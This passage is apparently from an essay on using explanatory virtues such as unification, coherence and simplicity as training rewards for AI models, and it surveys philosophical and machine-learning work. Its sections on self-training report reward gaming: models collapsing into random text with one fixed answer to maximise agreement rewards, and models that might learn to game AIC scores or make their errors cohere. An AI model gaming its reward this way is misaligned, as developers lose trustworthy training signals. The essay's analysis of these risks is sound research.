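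Myrvold applies the measure to Mars, which goes once round the sky in 1.88 years and appears to move backwards about every 2.14 years. If Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, Mars appears to reverse when Earth overtakes it, and the first number determines the second: 1.88/(1.88 − 1) ≈ 2.14. In a basic version of Ptolemy's system, where the planets circle the Earth while also moving on smaller circles, the two numbers are independent. Ptolemy's actual system tied the smaller circles to the sun's position, so it gained as much support from the data as Copernicus's did. Myrvold replies that the tied version was only one of many possible versions of the system and should have started with a much lower probability. Comparing the two systems therefore still requires a prior, even though calculating U does not.

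### What a reward would need to compute

A program that rewarded a model for unifying two facts in this sense would need six probabilities: those of each fact and of both together, with and without the theory. The probabilities without the theory have to average over its serious rivals. A theory written in ordinary prose doesn't include any of these numbers, so another model would have to estimate them, and doubling any estimate would change the score by one bit.

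The estimates would also have to rely on background knowledge like Myrvold's, which includes the general behaviour of the planets but not the exact figures. A language model trained on text saying that Mars orbits the Sun in 1.88 years may still use that figure in its estimates. If it gives both facts a probability near 1 whatever the theory, U will be close to zero.

The theory must also have open parameters. Once Copernicus had filled in the orbits and periods, his system implied both facts about Mars with certainty, so neither could add information about the other. For the same reason, the bare conjunction "p and q" scores zero if the facts were already independent. The measure therefore avoids Friedman's problem with "and", but somebody must decide which parts of a theory are its general form and which are parameters, and then assign probabilities to the parameter values.

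A developer could not reward U alone either. Suppose a theory links the two facts perfectly but gives each a probability of only 0.001. U rises to about 10 bits, although the theory makes the pair ten times less probable than it would be by coincidence. Adding the support from each fact separately corrects this, because that support is negative here. But a reward that includes all three terms is a reward for making the evidence probable.

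Myrvold makes this point in an imaginary dialogue where a preacher of unification tells a Bayesian to raise his confidence in a unifying hypothesis "exactly as much as you would anyway." A unification term is therefore useful when the rest of the reward scores facts one at a time, ignoring the connections between them. If the rest of the reward already scores the facts jointly, the term counts the same 3.3 bits twice and turns a tenfold advantage into a hundredfold one.

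### Objections to the measure

Marc Lange objected that Myrvold's measure can give a high score to a hypothesis that unifies nothing and a low score to one that does unify. *Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, takes up this dispute. Cases of both kinds are easy to construct. An example of the first is the bare claim that two coins always land the same way up, which scores a full bit but gives no reason for the match.

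In the opposite case, 1% of patients have an illness that always causes both a fever and a rash. Of the other patients, 10% have a fever and 10% have a rash, independently. Finding both symptoms raises the probability of the illness from 1% to about 50%, and most doctors would say that the diagnosis unifies them. But given the illness, both symptoms are certain, so they carry no information about each other. Without that assumption, they carry about 0.7 bits of information about each other, because everyone with the illness has both. U is therefore about −0.7 bits.

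Myrvold holds in *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2016) that only the kind of unification he measures adds to a theory's support. This fits the example, since each symptom supports the diagnosis separately. Castellani and colleagues reply that Myrvold counts too little as evidence and should include observations outside a theory's intended domain. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* also gives unification only a limited defence, arguing that no reasonable defender thinks a unifying explanation is always the more plausible one.

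Clark Glymour doubts that probabilities can capture explanation at all. Myrvold's measure supports this doubt because it is symmetric, so p always carries exactly as much information about q as q does about p. Explanation isn't symmetric, since the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse. Similarly, as Friedman points out, a falling barometer lets us predict a storm without explaining it. Myrvold can reply that he set out to measure evidential support, and claims to capture only one sense of unification. That is a good reply if the reward is meant to pick out true theories, but if it is meant to teach a model to explain, something else has to supply the direction from cause to effect.

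Forster, in *Discussion*, accepts that Myrvold has captured an important feature of unified theories but thinks its value is better understood through aims such as predictive accuracy. Forster and Sober had earlier argued that unified theories predict better because they are less likely to fit errors in the data. Myrvold objected that this advantage shrinks as measurements improve, while the support from U remains. The disagreement matters most to a developer where predictions can't be tested. If Forster is right, a unification reward there is a substitute for scoring forecasts, and it needs to be checked against real forecasts in areas where predictions can be tested.

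### When explanatory values become vices

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, place unification among other familiar reasons for liking an explanation. They take the logarithm of Bayes' theorem and split the result into terms that correspond to these reasons.

| Value | What it measures | When people can assess it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptiveness | How probable the explanation makes each fact on its own | After seeing the data |
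| Co-explanation | How much more probable it makes the facts together than it would if they were independent | After seeing the data |
| Power | The descriptiveness to expect if the explanation is true | Before seeing the data |
| Unification | The co-explanation to expect if the explanation is true | Before seeing the data |
| Simplicity | How few causes or parameters it needs, or how few words | Before seeing the data |

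Co-explanation is the first term of Myrvold's U, from which he subtracts the information that the facts carry about each other without the theory. The amount of co-explanation depends on how we describe the facts. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's example, a disease links a patient's temperature to the oxygen in the blood. If doctors recorded "temperature minus oxygenation" as a single quantity, the diagnosis would lose co-explanation and gain the same amount of descriptiveness, leaving only the sum of the two unchanged. A model that could choose its own variables could therefore raise its co-explanation without improving its theory, much as a suitable choice of language can make a theory shorter.

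Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that good reasoning gives the terms equal weight, and that characteristic errors come from giving one of them too much. Their main example is the conspiracy theory, which ties many odd facts together through hidden meetings and motives. It scores well on co-explanation but needs an elaborate set of plotters and cover-ups. Suppose such a theory gains 20 bits over the official account by connecting the facts and loses 30 because it is more complicated. It is then 10 bits behind, but someone who counts co-explanation twice will put it 10 bits ahead.

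The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, which suggests a stable habit of reasoning. In one experiment, leading people to see illusory patterns in stock returns also increased their belief in conspiracy theories. Both findings are consistent with a misplaced weight, but neither measures the weights. Laboratory studies have also found people preferring the less unifying of two explanations, so overvaluing unification can't be universal. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that social processes help sustain such beliefs, and that some conspiracies are real.

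Even so, the same double counting of unification occurs in training when a developer adds a unification bonus to a reward that already scores facts jointly.

### Credit for deriving a principle

*The Coherence Principle* (Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues, 2026) proposes crediting a physics model for deriving an established principle that other models have to assume. "Coherence" here means agreement with well-tested principles such as the conservation of energy. A model's score C rises by 1 for every such principle it breaks without independent justification, and falls by 1 for every principle it derives from something deeper. Its prior is proportional to e^(−C), so each unit of C changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

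In Newton's theory, for example, the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, but the theory doesn't explain why. The equality follows from general relativity. Judged by the principles that physicists accepted in 1915, Newtonian gravity gets a penalty of at least 2 and general relativity gets a credit of 1. The credit raises the prior odds in favour of general relativity from about 7:1 to about 20:1.

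Jimenez and colleagues attach four conditions. The derivation must start from assumptions that are more fundamental than the principle or independent of it, which excludes "X, therefore X". The model must not explain the principle by breaking another one. Physicists must agree that the principle had lacked an explanation. And the deeper assumptions must have testable consequences of their own, just as general relativity predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun.

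Myrvold's treatment of Ptolemy suggests why such a credit is reasonable. A theory that merely assumes the two masses are equal could have assumed another ratio, so it is one version among many and should start with a lower probability. But Bayes' theorem would make the size of the credit depend on how precisely people had measured the equality. If the rival theory could have put the ratio anywhere in a range a million times wider than the measurements allow, it should lose about 20 bits, while the credit is worth only 1.4 bits. If the measurements are also part of the data used to compare the theories, the credit counts them twice. Jimenez and colleagues suggest setting the penalty for breaking a principle by how often principle-breaking models have won past disputes (roughly 20–40% of the time), but that record doesn't show how much credit a derivation should get.

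The historical tests are weak evidence, because the cases were already settled when Jimenez and colleagues chose them, and the results depend heavily on which principles are listed. General relativity breaks four principles when judged by the physics of 1900, so it gets about 0.018 times the weight of a theory that breaks none. In the mid-1950s, most physicists would have listed parity, the rule that the laws of nature are the same in a mirror. The method would then have favoured theories that obey parity, shortly before experiments showed that the weak nuclear force violates it. Jimenez and colleagues answer that parity did not belong on the list because nobody had tested it for that force. This is true, but anyone using the method at the time would first have had to notice that the test was missing.

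They offer the method as a prior that strong data can override, and they advise reporting results both with and without the credit. If a developer used it as a training signal, a judge would have to decide whether each derivation met the four conditions, and there might be no later data to correct a mistake. The credit also requires a list of well-tested principles. Physics has one, but philosophers would agree on hardly any principles to include, and a virtue reward would be more useful in their field.

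## The view that coherence is enough to learn from

Coherentists hold that claims can be justified by supporting one another, so they don't need an agreed list of principles. AI researchers have built training methods on this idea, and some of these methods work surprisingly well, at least for a while.

### BonJour on whole systems of belief

If every belief needs a reason and every reason needs another, justification never ends. Foundationalists end the chain of reasons at beliefs that need no further support. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and that each belief is justified by belonging to the system rather than by its place in a chain. A system is more coherent when inferences connect its beliefs, and less coherent when it contains unexplained anomalies or splits into unconnected parts. BonJour gave no rule for combining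 these criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a larger system has room for more connections. A reward that counted connections would therefore favour long theories.

The standard objection is that many incompatible systems can be equally coherent. A careful novelist can make a story as coherent as a true history. Most coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs close to experience, which BonJour called "cognitively spontaneous".

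### Thagard's network of claims

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines coherence so that a computer can calculate it. Claims that explain or imply one another get a positive link, and claims that contradict or compete with one another get a negative link. We then accept or reject each claim. A positive link counts if we accept both its claims or reject both, and a negative link counts if we accept one and reject the other. The coherence of a set of choices is the total weight of the links that count.

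Suppose the street and the roofs are wet. Rain would explain both, while a street-cleaning lorry would explain only the wet street. A positive link of weight 1 connects each hypothesis to each fact it explains, making three in total, and a negative link of weight 2 connects the two competing hypotheses.

| Accepted claims (the rest are rejected) | Weight of links that count | With 1 added for each accepted observation |
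| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, wet street, wet roofs | 4 | 6 |
| Lorry, wet street | 4 | 5 |
| Rain, wet roofs | 4 | 5 |
| Lorry only | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 3 | 5 |

The links alone leave four sortings tied, including one in which the lorry explanation is accepted and every claim that something is wet is rejected. Swapping the accepted and rejected claims in any sorting leaves the count for every link unchanged, so links can never distinguish a sorting from its reverse. Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence breaks such ties with a principle of data priority, which gives reports of observations some acceptability of their own. The rain explanation then comes out ahead, but the theory no longer relies on coherence alone. Another of its principles adds a preference for simplicity by lowering coherence when an explanation needs more hypotheses.

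With 100 claims there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sortings, and no known method finds the best one efficiently in every case. Thagard's program ECHO searches for a good one with a small neural network. Each claim is a unit that starts with an activation of 0.01. In every round, units with a positive link push each other's activation in the same direction, and units with a negative link push in opposite directions. When the activations stop changing, ECHO accepts the claims whose activation is above a threshold, such as zero. Thagard and others have applied it to more than a dozen scientific and legal disputes, some with over 150 claims, and the network always settled within 200 rounds. But people supplied the links, knowing how the disputes had ended. To use ECHO's output as a reward, a developer would first need someone to decide which claims explain which, and this would take most of the effort.

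### Internal Coherence Maximization

A language model can take over that work, because it already gives some answers a higher probability once it has seen others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use this to train a model on labels it has produced itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the rest. If xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label, such as "true" or "false", then

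mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

The score to maximise is

U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α is usually between 20 and 50. A contradiction is something simple, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without this term, the search could give every example the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable and useless.

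The search for good labels works as follows:

1. Pick about eight examples and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.
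5. Repeat from step 2, and finally train the model on the finished labels.

T starts at 10, so the search initially keeps 61% of changes that lower U by 5, but by the thousandth step it keeps only about 2% of them. Keeping some of these changes lets the search recover from bad early guesses. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels could consistently favour honesty and correct code, or lying and cheating. Thagard's network has the same reversal problem. ICM can choose between the two because the pretrained model was trained on a great deal of text in which people use "harmless"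 in the ordinary way. Human writing therefore has the same role in ICM that observations have in Thagard's network.

The table shows the percentage of test cases that Meta's Llama models judged correctly after training on different labels. The last column gives the results for CCS, an earlier method that relies on logical consistency alone.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Crowdsourced human labels | CCS |
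| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have limited the model's performance. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies that ICM had labelled, and used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding, where human labels are probably most accurate. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure agreement with that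 model's standards.

These are strong results, but they concern knowledge the model already had. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. They also found that ICM's labels worked better as examples for the model than equally accurate labels with random errors, probably because even ICM's mistakes followed the model's own understanding of the task. That helps when the understanding is nearly right. A new scientific theory may be more like the rule about the sun, in that nothing the model has learned makes it the natural answer.

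### Self-improvement as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability:

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1).

The number −χ is, up to rounding, the length in bits of the answers in a code based on the model. Maximising coherence is therefore a form of minimum description length in which a pretrained model supplies the language. The model is a better choice than an arbitrary programming language because it has learned from an enormous amount of text, but errors common in that text will also get short descriptions.

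Several methods fit this definition, some more closely than others. Debate, in which two copies of a model repeatedly revise opposing arguments in response to each other, fits it exactly. Simple bootstrapping, in which a model answers questions one after another using its earlier answers as examples, approximates it. ICM maximises a quantity closely related to χ, but it predicts each label from all the others rather than only from the earlier ones.

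In one of their examples, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, including mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with χ = −1.74 against −2.51 for each of the others, and the most likely to be entirely right. However, mustard has a 35% chance of being right about the burgers and ketchup has a 35% chance for the chips, while mayonnaise has only 30% for each. On average, answering mayonnaise for both gets 0.6 answers right, while answering mustard for burgers and ketchup for chips gets 0.7.

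Qiu and colleagues first prove a guarantee much like the one for short rules. If N labelled examples are a random sample of the questions, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 10,000 labelled examples and 99% confidence, answers that take 200 bits could be off by about 14 percentage points, and answers that take 20 bits by about 5. Without labels, there is no such guarantee.

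In their main theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that penalise description length, a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that produces the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. The theorem assumes that δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) far exceeds the length of the answers, so for answers of 200 bits, δ would have to be far below 2⁻²⁰⁰. The definition of coherence also assumes that the order in which a model sees examples makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models. Qiu and colleagues stress that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they haven't tested their method against rivals. They only conjecture that maximising coherence without any labels is equivalent to maximising accuracy with this penalty, and ICM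 depends on something like that conjecture.

Their experiments are encouraging but small. In one, a Llama model with a billion parameters revised its answers to 100 maths problems over 40 rounds, each time using some of its other answers as examples. Its accuracy started at 25%, peaked at 46% about halfway through the average run, and ended at 36%. Half the new answers had to be drawn independently of the current ones, because otherwise some runs collapsed into a narrow range of poor answers. In another test, a very small model judged honest and misleading solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5. It rated the misleading solutions as more probable when it judged each solution alone, but they fitted less well with solutions to related problems, so they could be detected by measuring coherence. However, GPT-5 had simply been instructed to mislead, whereas a model trained to maximise coherence might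 learn to make its errors fit together.

### Witnesses and copies

C. I. Lewis defended coherence by comparing it to the agreement of unreliable witnesses. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the right one with probability 0.4 and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. Two independent witnesses are both right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They agree on a wrong suspect with probability 9 × (0.6/9)² = 0.04. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, and a third independent witness who agreed would raise it to 0.96.

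If the second witness copies the first, the two will agree whether or not the first is right, and the probability stays at 0.4. The two reports are word for word the same as in the first case, so anyone who read only the reports couldn't tell the cases apart.

Coherence can strengthen existing support for a belief but can't create it, even when the sources are independent. If witnesses name suspects at random and each has a 0.1 probability of being right, then two who agree still have a 0.1 probability of being right. BonJour had claimed that agreement between independent witnesses could justify belief even if no witness had any credibility alone. The philosopher Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that it can't under the usual definition of independence.

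Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no informative measure of coherence guarantees that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and have some credibility. Suppose two witnesses agree on one of ten suspects, and in another case two witnesses agree on one of two. One common measure of coherence divides the probability that both reports are true by the product of their separate probabilities. It gives the first agreement a score of 10 and the second a score of 2. The table shows how likely each agreement is to be true if a witness either knows the answer or guesses at random.

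| Chance that a witness knows | Agreement on one of ten | Agreement on one of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The more coherent pair is more likely to be right if the witnesses are fairly reliable and less likely if they aren't. Olsson's proof works the same way for any measure of coherence, choosing a reliability at which the measure gives the wrong order. Bovens and Hartmann use the same method with sets of three claims.

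Coherentists have replies to the theorems. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost every established measure of coherence, higher coherence goes with higher probability in most cases. Poston (2021) argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that the theorems have limited significance for the theory of knowledge, partly because a theory like Thagard's doesn't measure coherence by probabilities. A developer might accept a signal that is right in most cases, but it is harder to do without independent sources, which a model that learns from its own answers doesn't have.

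All of a model's answers come from the same parameters and training data. Sampling is partly random, so taking a vote can remove slips that occur in only some answers, but it can't remove a misconception that the samples share. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on a certain type of question, and its errors all fall on the same wrong answer. Two samples agree on the right answer with probability 0.16 and on the wrong one with probability 0.36. When they agree, they are right only 31% of the time, which makes the agreed answer less credible than a single sample.

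### Training on majority votes

Researchers have tested this view by rewarding models for agreeing with themselves. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it will be tested on without showing it the answers. The model produces 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. This training raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on an easier set of maths problems. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

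As the model improved, so did its majority votes, and it became more accurate than its original majority had been. This is good evidence that a model can learn from agreement, at least when its right answers match more often than its wrong ones. The size of the gains is less certain, because Wen and colleagues note that even random rewards raise the benchmark scores of Qwen models, probably because these models had already seen the problems. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not known to have this issue, improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024.

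Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a similar method for longer, with 32 answers per question. At first, the model improved about as fast as one rewarded for correct answers, and its accuracy on separate test problems peaked at roughly double the starting level. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. On an easier set, accuracy collapsed after more than two passes through the problems. The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

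A model rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer does best by always giving the same answer. It then gets an average reward of 1, even if that answer is wrong, compared with 0.625 if 20 of its 32 answers agree. Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead rewards a model's confidence in its own output. Confidence has the same weakness, since a model can be just as certain of a wrong answer as of a right one.

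A model can also learn wrong answers without collapsing in this way. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer wins the vote and is rewarded, so the model gives it more often and it wins the next vote by more. The paper proposes checking answers with an external tool. *Co-rewarding* (2025) makes the votes less dependent on one another by comparing answers across different views of the data and taking the reward from something other than the model's current state, which made training more stable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the majority is large, and otherwise concentrates on ruling out unlikely answers.

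Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error: chance, because a small sample of answers may have a different majority from a large one, and bias, when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Their method gives less weight to votes that chance could easily have changed, and it equalled or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It doesn't remove the bias, which they say nobody can generally identify without outside supervision. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

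Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaked. Philosophers have no comparable set for most of their questions, so a developer training a model on philosophy would see only the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that failures of self-training can stay hidden while the reward continues to rise.

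## The view that only tested predictions should be rewarded

When developers reward a model for agreeing with itself, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. This is much less likely if the reward depends on measurements that the model can't influence. Those who would reward only tested predictions can accept that simplicity and unification help people find theories that predict well, or make theories easier to use, and still hold that neither benefit is a reason to reward the virtues themselves.

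### Akaike's estimate of predictive accuracy

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that simplicity matters because complicated theories tend to overfit, which means that they match the random errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern. They relied on Akaike's formula of 1973, now known as the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers in a family of theories and L is the probability that the family's best-fitting member gives to the data. Lower scores are better.

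Suppose a student fits a straight line and a wavy curve to the same readings. The line has three adjustable numbers (its slope, its height and the typical size of the errors), and its ln L is −12. The curve has eight, and its ln L is −9. The line scores 6 + 24 = 30 and the curve scores 16 + 18 = 34. The line has the better score because it is lower, although the curve makes the existing readings about 20 times as probable.

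Dividing AIC by −2 gives ln L − k, which is −15 for the line and −17 for the curve. These values estimate the average log-probability of a new set of readings of the same size under each fitted theory. New readings should therefore be about e² ≈ 7 times as probable under the line as under the curve.

A simpler case shows why the formula subtracts k. The student weighs a stone 25 times on a scale whose typical error is known, and takes the mean of the readings as the stone's weight. The mean fits those 25 readings better than the true weight does, because the student calculated it from them. On average, its ln L is higher by 1/2. On 25 new readings, its ln L is lower than that of the true weight by 1/2, again on average. Fitting one adjustable number therefore makes ln L higher on the original readings than on new ones by an average of 1, and each further adjustable number adds about 1 more.

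The estimate assumes that the new readings come from the same source as the old ones, that the family includes something close to the truth, and that there are many readings for each adjustable number. For small samples, statisticians often add 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of readings. With 20 readings, this raises the line's score to 31.5 and the curve's to 47.1. The correction makes no sense for a neural network with more parameters than observations. Even with plenty of data, adding one useless adjustable number to a family improves its AIC score about 16% of the time.

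Forster (2002), in *The new science of simplicity*, concludes that no method of choosing between families is best in all conditions. BIC replaces AIC's 2k with k ln n, so its penalty grows with n, the number of readings. BIC does better than AIC when extra complexity hardly reduces a family's systematic error, and worse when extra complexity reduces that error enough to outweigh the less stable estimates it brings.

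Forster and Sober's argument doesn't depend on the world being simple. As with minimum description length, a line can be the better choice even if the truth is a curve, because a few readings aren't enough to estimate the curve's eight parameters accurately.

They also raised a problem for the formula. Suppose the student fits the curve, freezes its eight numbers at their best values, and presents the result as a theory with nothing to adjust. Then k is 0 and ln L is still −9, so the frozen curve scores 18 and beats the line, although it makes the same predictions as when it scored 34. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that weighing fit against simplicity works only for theories that we had some reason to consider independently of the current data. A program that calculated AIC from the text of a theory couldn't check whether the theory met that condition,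 and a model trained on the scores could learn to freeze its numbers. New readings would reveal the frozen curve's errors whatever the stated value of k. A developer with enough data to hold some back can therefore measure predictive accuracy directly instead of estimating it with AIC.

### Van Fraassen on using theories and believing them

In his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen argues that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning right about everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. Virtues beyond fit to observation, such as elegance, simplicity and explanatory power, can be good reasons to use a theory, but on his account none of them is a reason to believe what it implies about unobservable things like electrons.

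The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* sets out van Fraassen's reasons. He dismisses as "surely absurd" the idea that a simple world is more probable than a complicated one. He also points out that false theories can explain a great deal. Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides, and Niels Bohr's model of the atom explains the spectrum of hydrogen, but physicists no longer think either is true. Some philosophers reply that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were false. Van Fraassen answers that scientists discard the theories that fail, so the success of the rest isn't surprising. Training selects a model's parameters in a similar way, and they can predict well without representing the true causes.

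The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected that this isn't cautious enough, because our evidence fits the claim that a theory is right about everything observed so far just as well as the claim that it is right about everything observable. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen replied that if science aimed only at the truth about past observations, nobody would have a scientific reason to do an experiment that produced something new. John Norton makes nearly the opposite objection in *Constructive empiricism*, arguing that the view is deeply sceptical because it denies that we can learn from experience.

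Mohammadian gives the virtues a larger role, using the example of the scanning electron microscope, which forms images by sweeping a beam of electrons across a specimen. To build one, engineers needed a theory of electrons that was consistent, accurate at the nanometre scale, and broad enough to cover the magnetic lenses, the specimen and the detectors. Mohammadian concludes that a theory must have an impressive balance of virtues before anyone can detect the things it posits. Those who would reward only tested predictions can accept this and still withhold the theory's reward until the microscope works.

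### Naturalness in particle physics

For decades, particle physicists have relied on something like an explanatory virtue, with little new data to correct them. In *Screams for Explanation*, Hossenfelder (2018) examines their preference for "natural" theories, in which numbers without units are not much larger or smaller than 1 unless something explains why. The mass of the Higgs boson breaks this rule. Quantum contributions to it are at least 13 orders of magnitude larger than the measured mass, so another term has to cancel nearly all of them. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, would make the contributions cancel automatically if the partners were light enough. The Large Hadron Collider had found no such partners when Hossenfelder wrote.

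Physicists justify naturalness by saying that such a close cancellation is improbable. Hossenfelder replies that nobody knows the probability distribution, because we can observe only one universe. The probability depends on the distribution chosen. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it has one chance in ten trillion of being below 10⁻¹³. If its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere between −20 and 0, the chance is 35%.

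The record of naturalness is also poor. Hossenfelder knows of only one successful prediction based on it, the charm quark. In two other cases, physicists recognised a naturalness problem only after they observed the particles that solved it. She also lists three failures: the Higgs mass, the energy of empty space, and the near-absence of a certain asymmetry in the strong nuclear force. This is a small sample, and counting the Higgs mass as a failure assumes that no natural explanation will be found later.

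In *Lost in Math* (2018), Hossenfelder argues that the pursuit of beauty has led physics astray. Wilczek (2018) replies in *Has elegance betrayed physics?* that symmetry is at the core of the standard model, the accepted theory of particles, and helped physicists discover it. He also credits unified theories with predicting small neutrino masses, which experiments later found. In his view, Hossenfelder's real target is the self-satisfaction of physicists who think their ideas are too good to need testing.

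In *Lost in Math?*, Butterfield (2019) agrees with Hossenfelder that judgements of beauty are fallible and have no secure connection with truth. Kepler, for instance, tried to explain the sizes of the planets' orbits by fitting regular solids between them, and we now regard those sizes as accidents of the solar system's history. But Butterfield thinks that physicists already know this and use beauty only as a rough guide.

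There is also dispute over whether naturalness is a matter of beauty at all. Grinbaum (2009), in *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?*, finds that many physicists call it an aesthetic criterion, and attributes its practical usefulness largely to sociological factors. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) defends a version called autonomy of scales, according to which physics at low energies should not depend sensitively on details at much higher energies. Hossenfelder distinguishes this from the fact that we can calculate the moon's orbit without knowing what its electrons are doing, which holds whether or not a theory is natural. Naturalness concerns sensitivity to changes in the constants of nature, which nobody can change.

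### Pursuing a theory and accepting it

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that pursuing a theory and accepting it need different standards. Pursuing a theory means spending time and money developing and testing it, while accepting it means believing it, or at least relying on its predictions. Suppose one theory has a 5% chance of being right and takes a week to test, while its rival has a 50% chance and takes ten years. A laboratory could sensibly pursue the first theory immediately while believing that it is probably false. Simplicity can be a reason to pursue a theory even if it isn't evidence for the theory, because simple theories are often easier to test and quicker to refute.

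On this view, training should compute the reward only from predictions about held-out data, and use virtues only to choose which ideas to test. For example, a model could propose fifty theories of a chemical reaction, and a program could select the five simplest. The model would then use each theory to state probabilities for the results of new experiments, and its reward would be the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. This score favours honest probabilities. If a result has a 70% chance, stating 70% scores −0.61 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.76.

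Simplicity can still influence the training signal. Theories that the program rejects are never rewarded, so over many rounds the model will learn to propose the kind of theory that the program accepts. A developer could limit this by testing a few randomly chosen rejected theories and rewarding them on the results, which would also show how often the program rejects good ones. Chemists could probably run these extra tests. In fundamental physics, some tests are infeasible. Butterfield cites Hossenfelder's estimate that directly reaching the energies relevant to quantum gravity would take an accelerator about the size of the Milky Way.

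Hossenfelder's paper is about pursuit, since she asks which hypotheses are "worthy of test". If she is right, bad criteria for choosing hypotheses can waste decades even when nobody accepts a theory without evidence. Explanatory virtues could therefore still do harm by guiding which hypotheses get tested, even if they are kept out of the reward.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The best evidence against rewarding prediction alone comes from an experiment on planetary motion. Kepler could predict where the planets would be by treating their orbits as ellipses, while Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained only on prediction would make the advance from Kepler to Newton.

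They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that predicting a position became like predicting the next word in a text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

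Vafa and colleagues then examined how the model generalised from a little new information:

1. They made a set of 100 examples in which the answer was a simple function of the quantities that matter in Newton's physics, namely the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.
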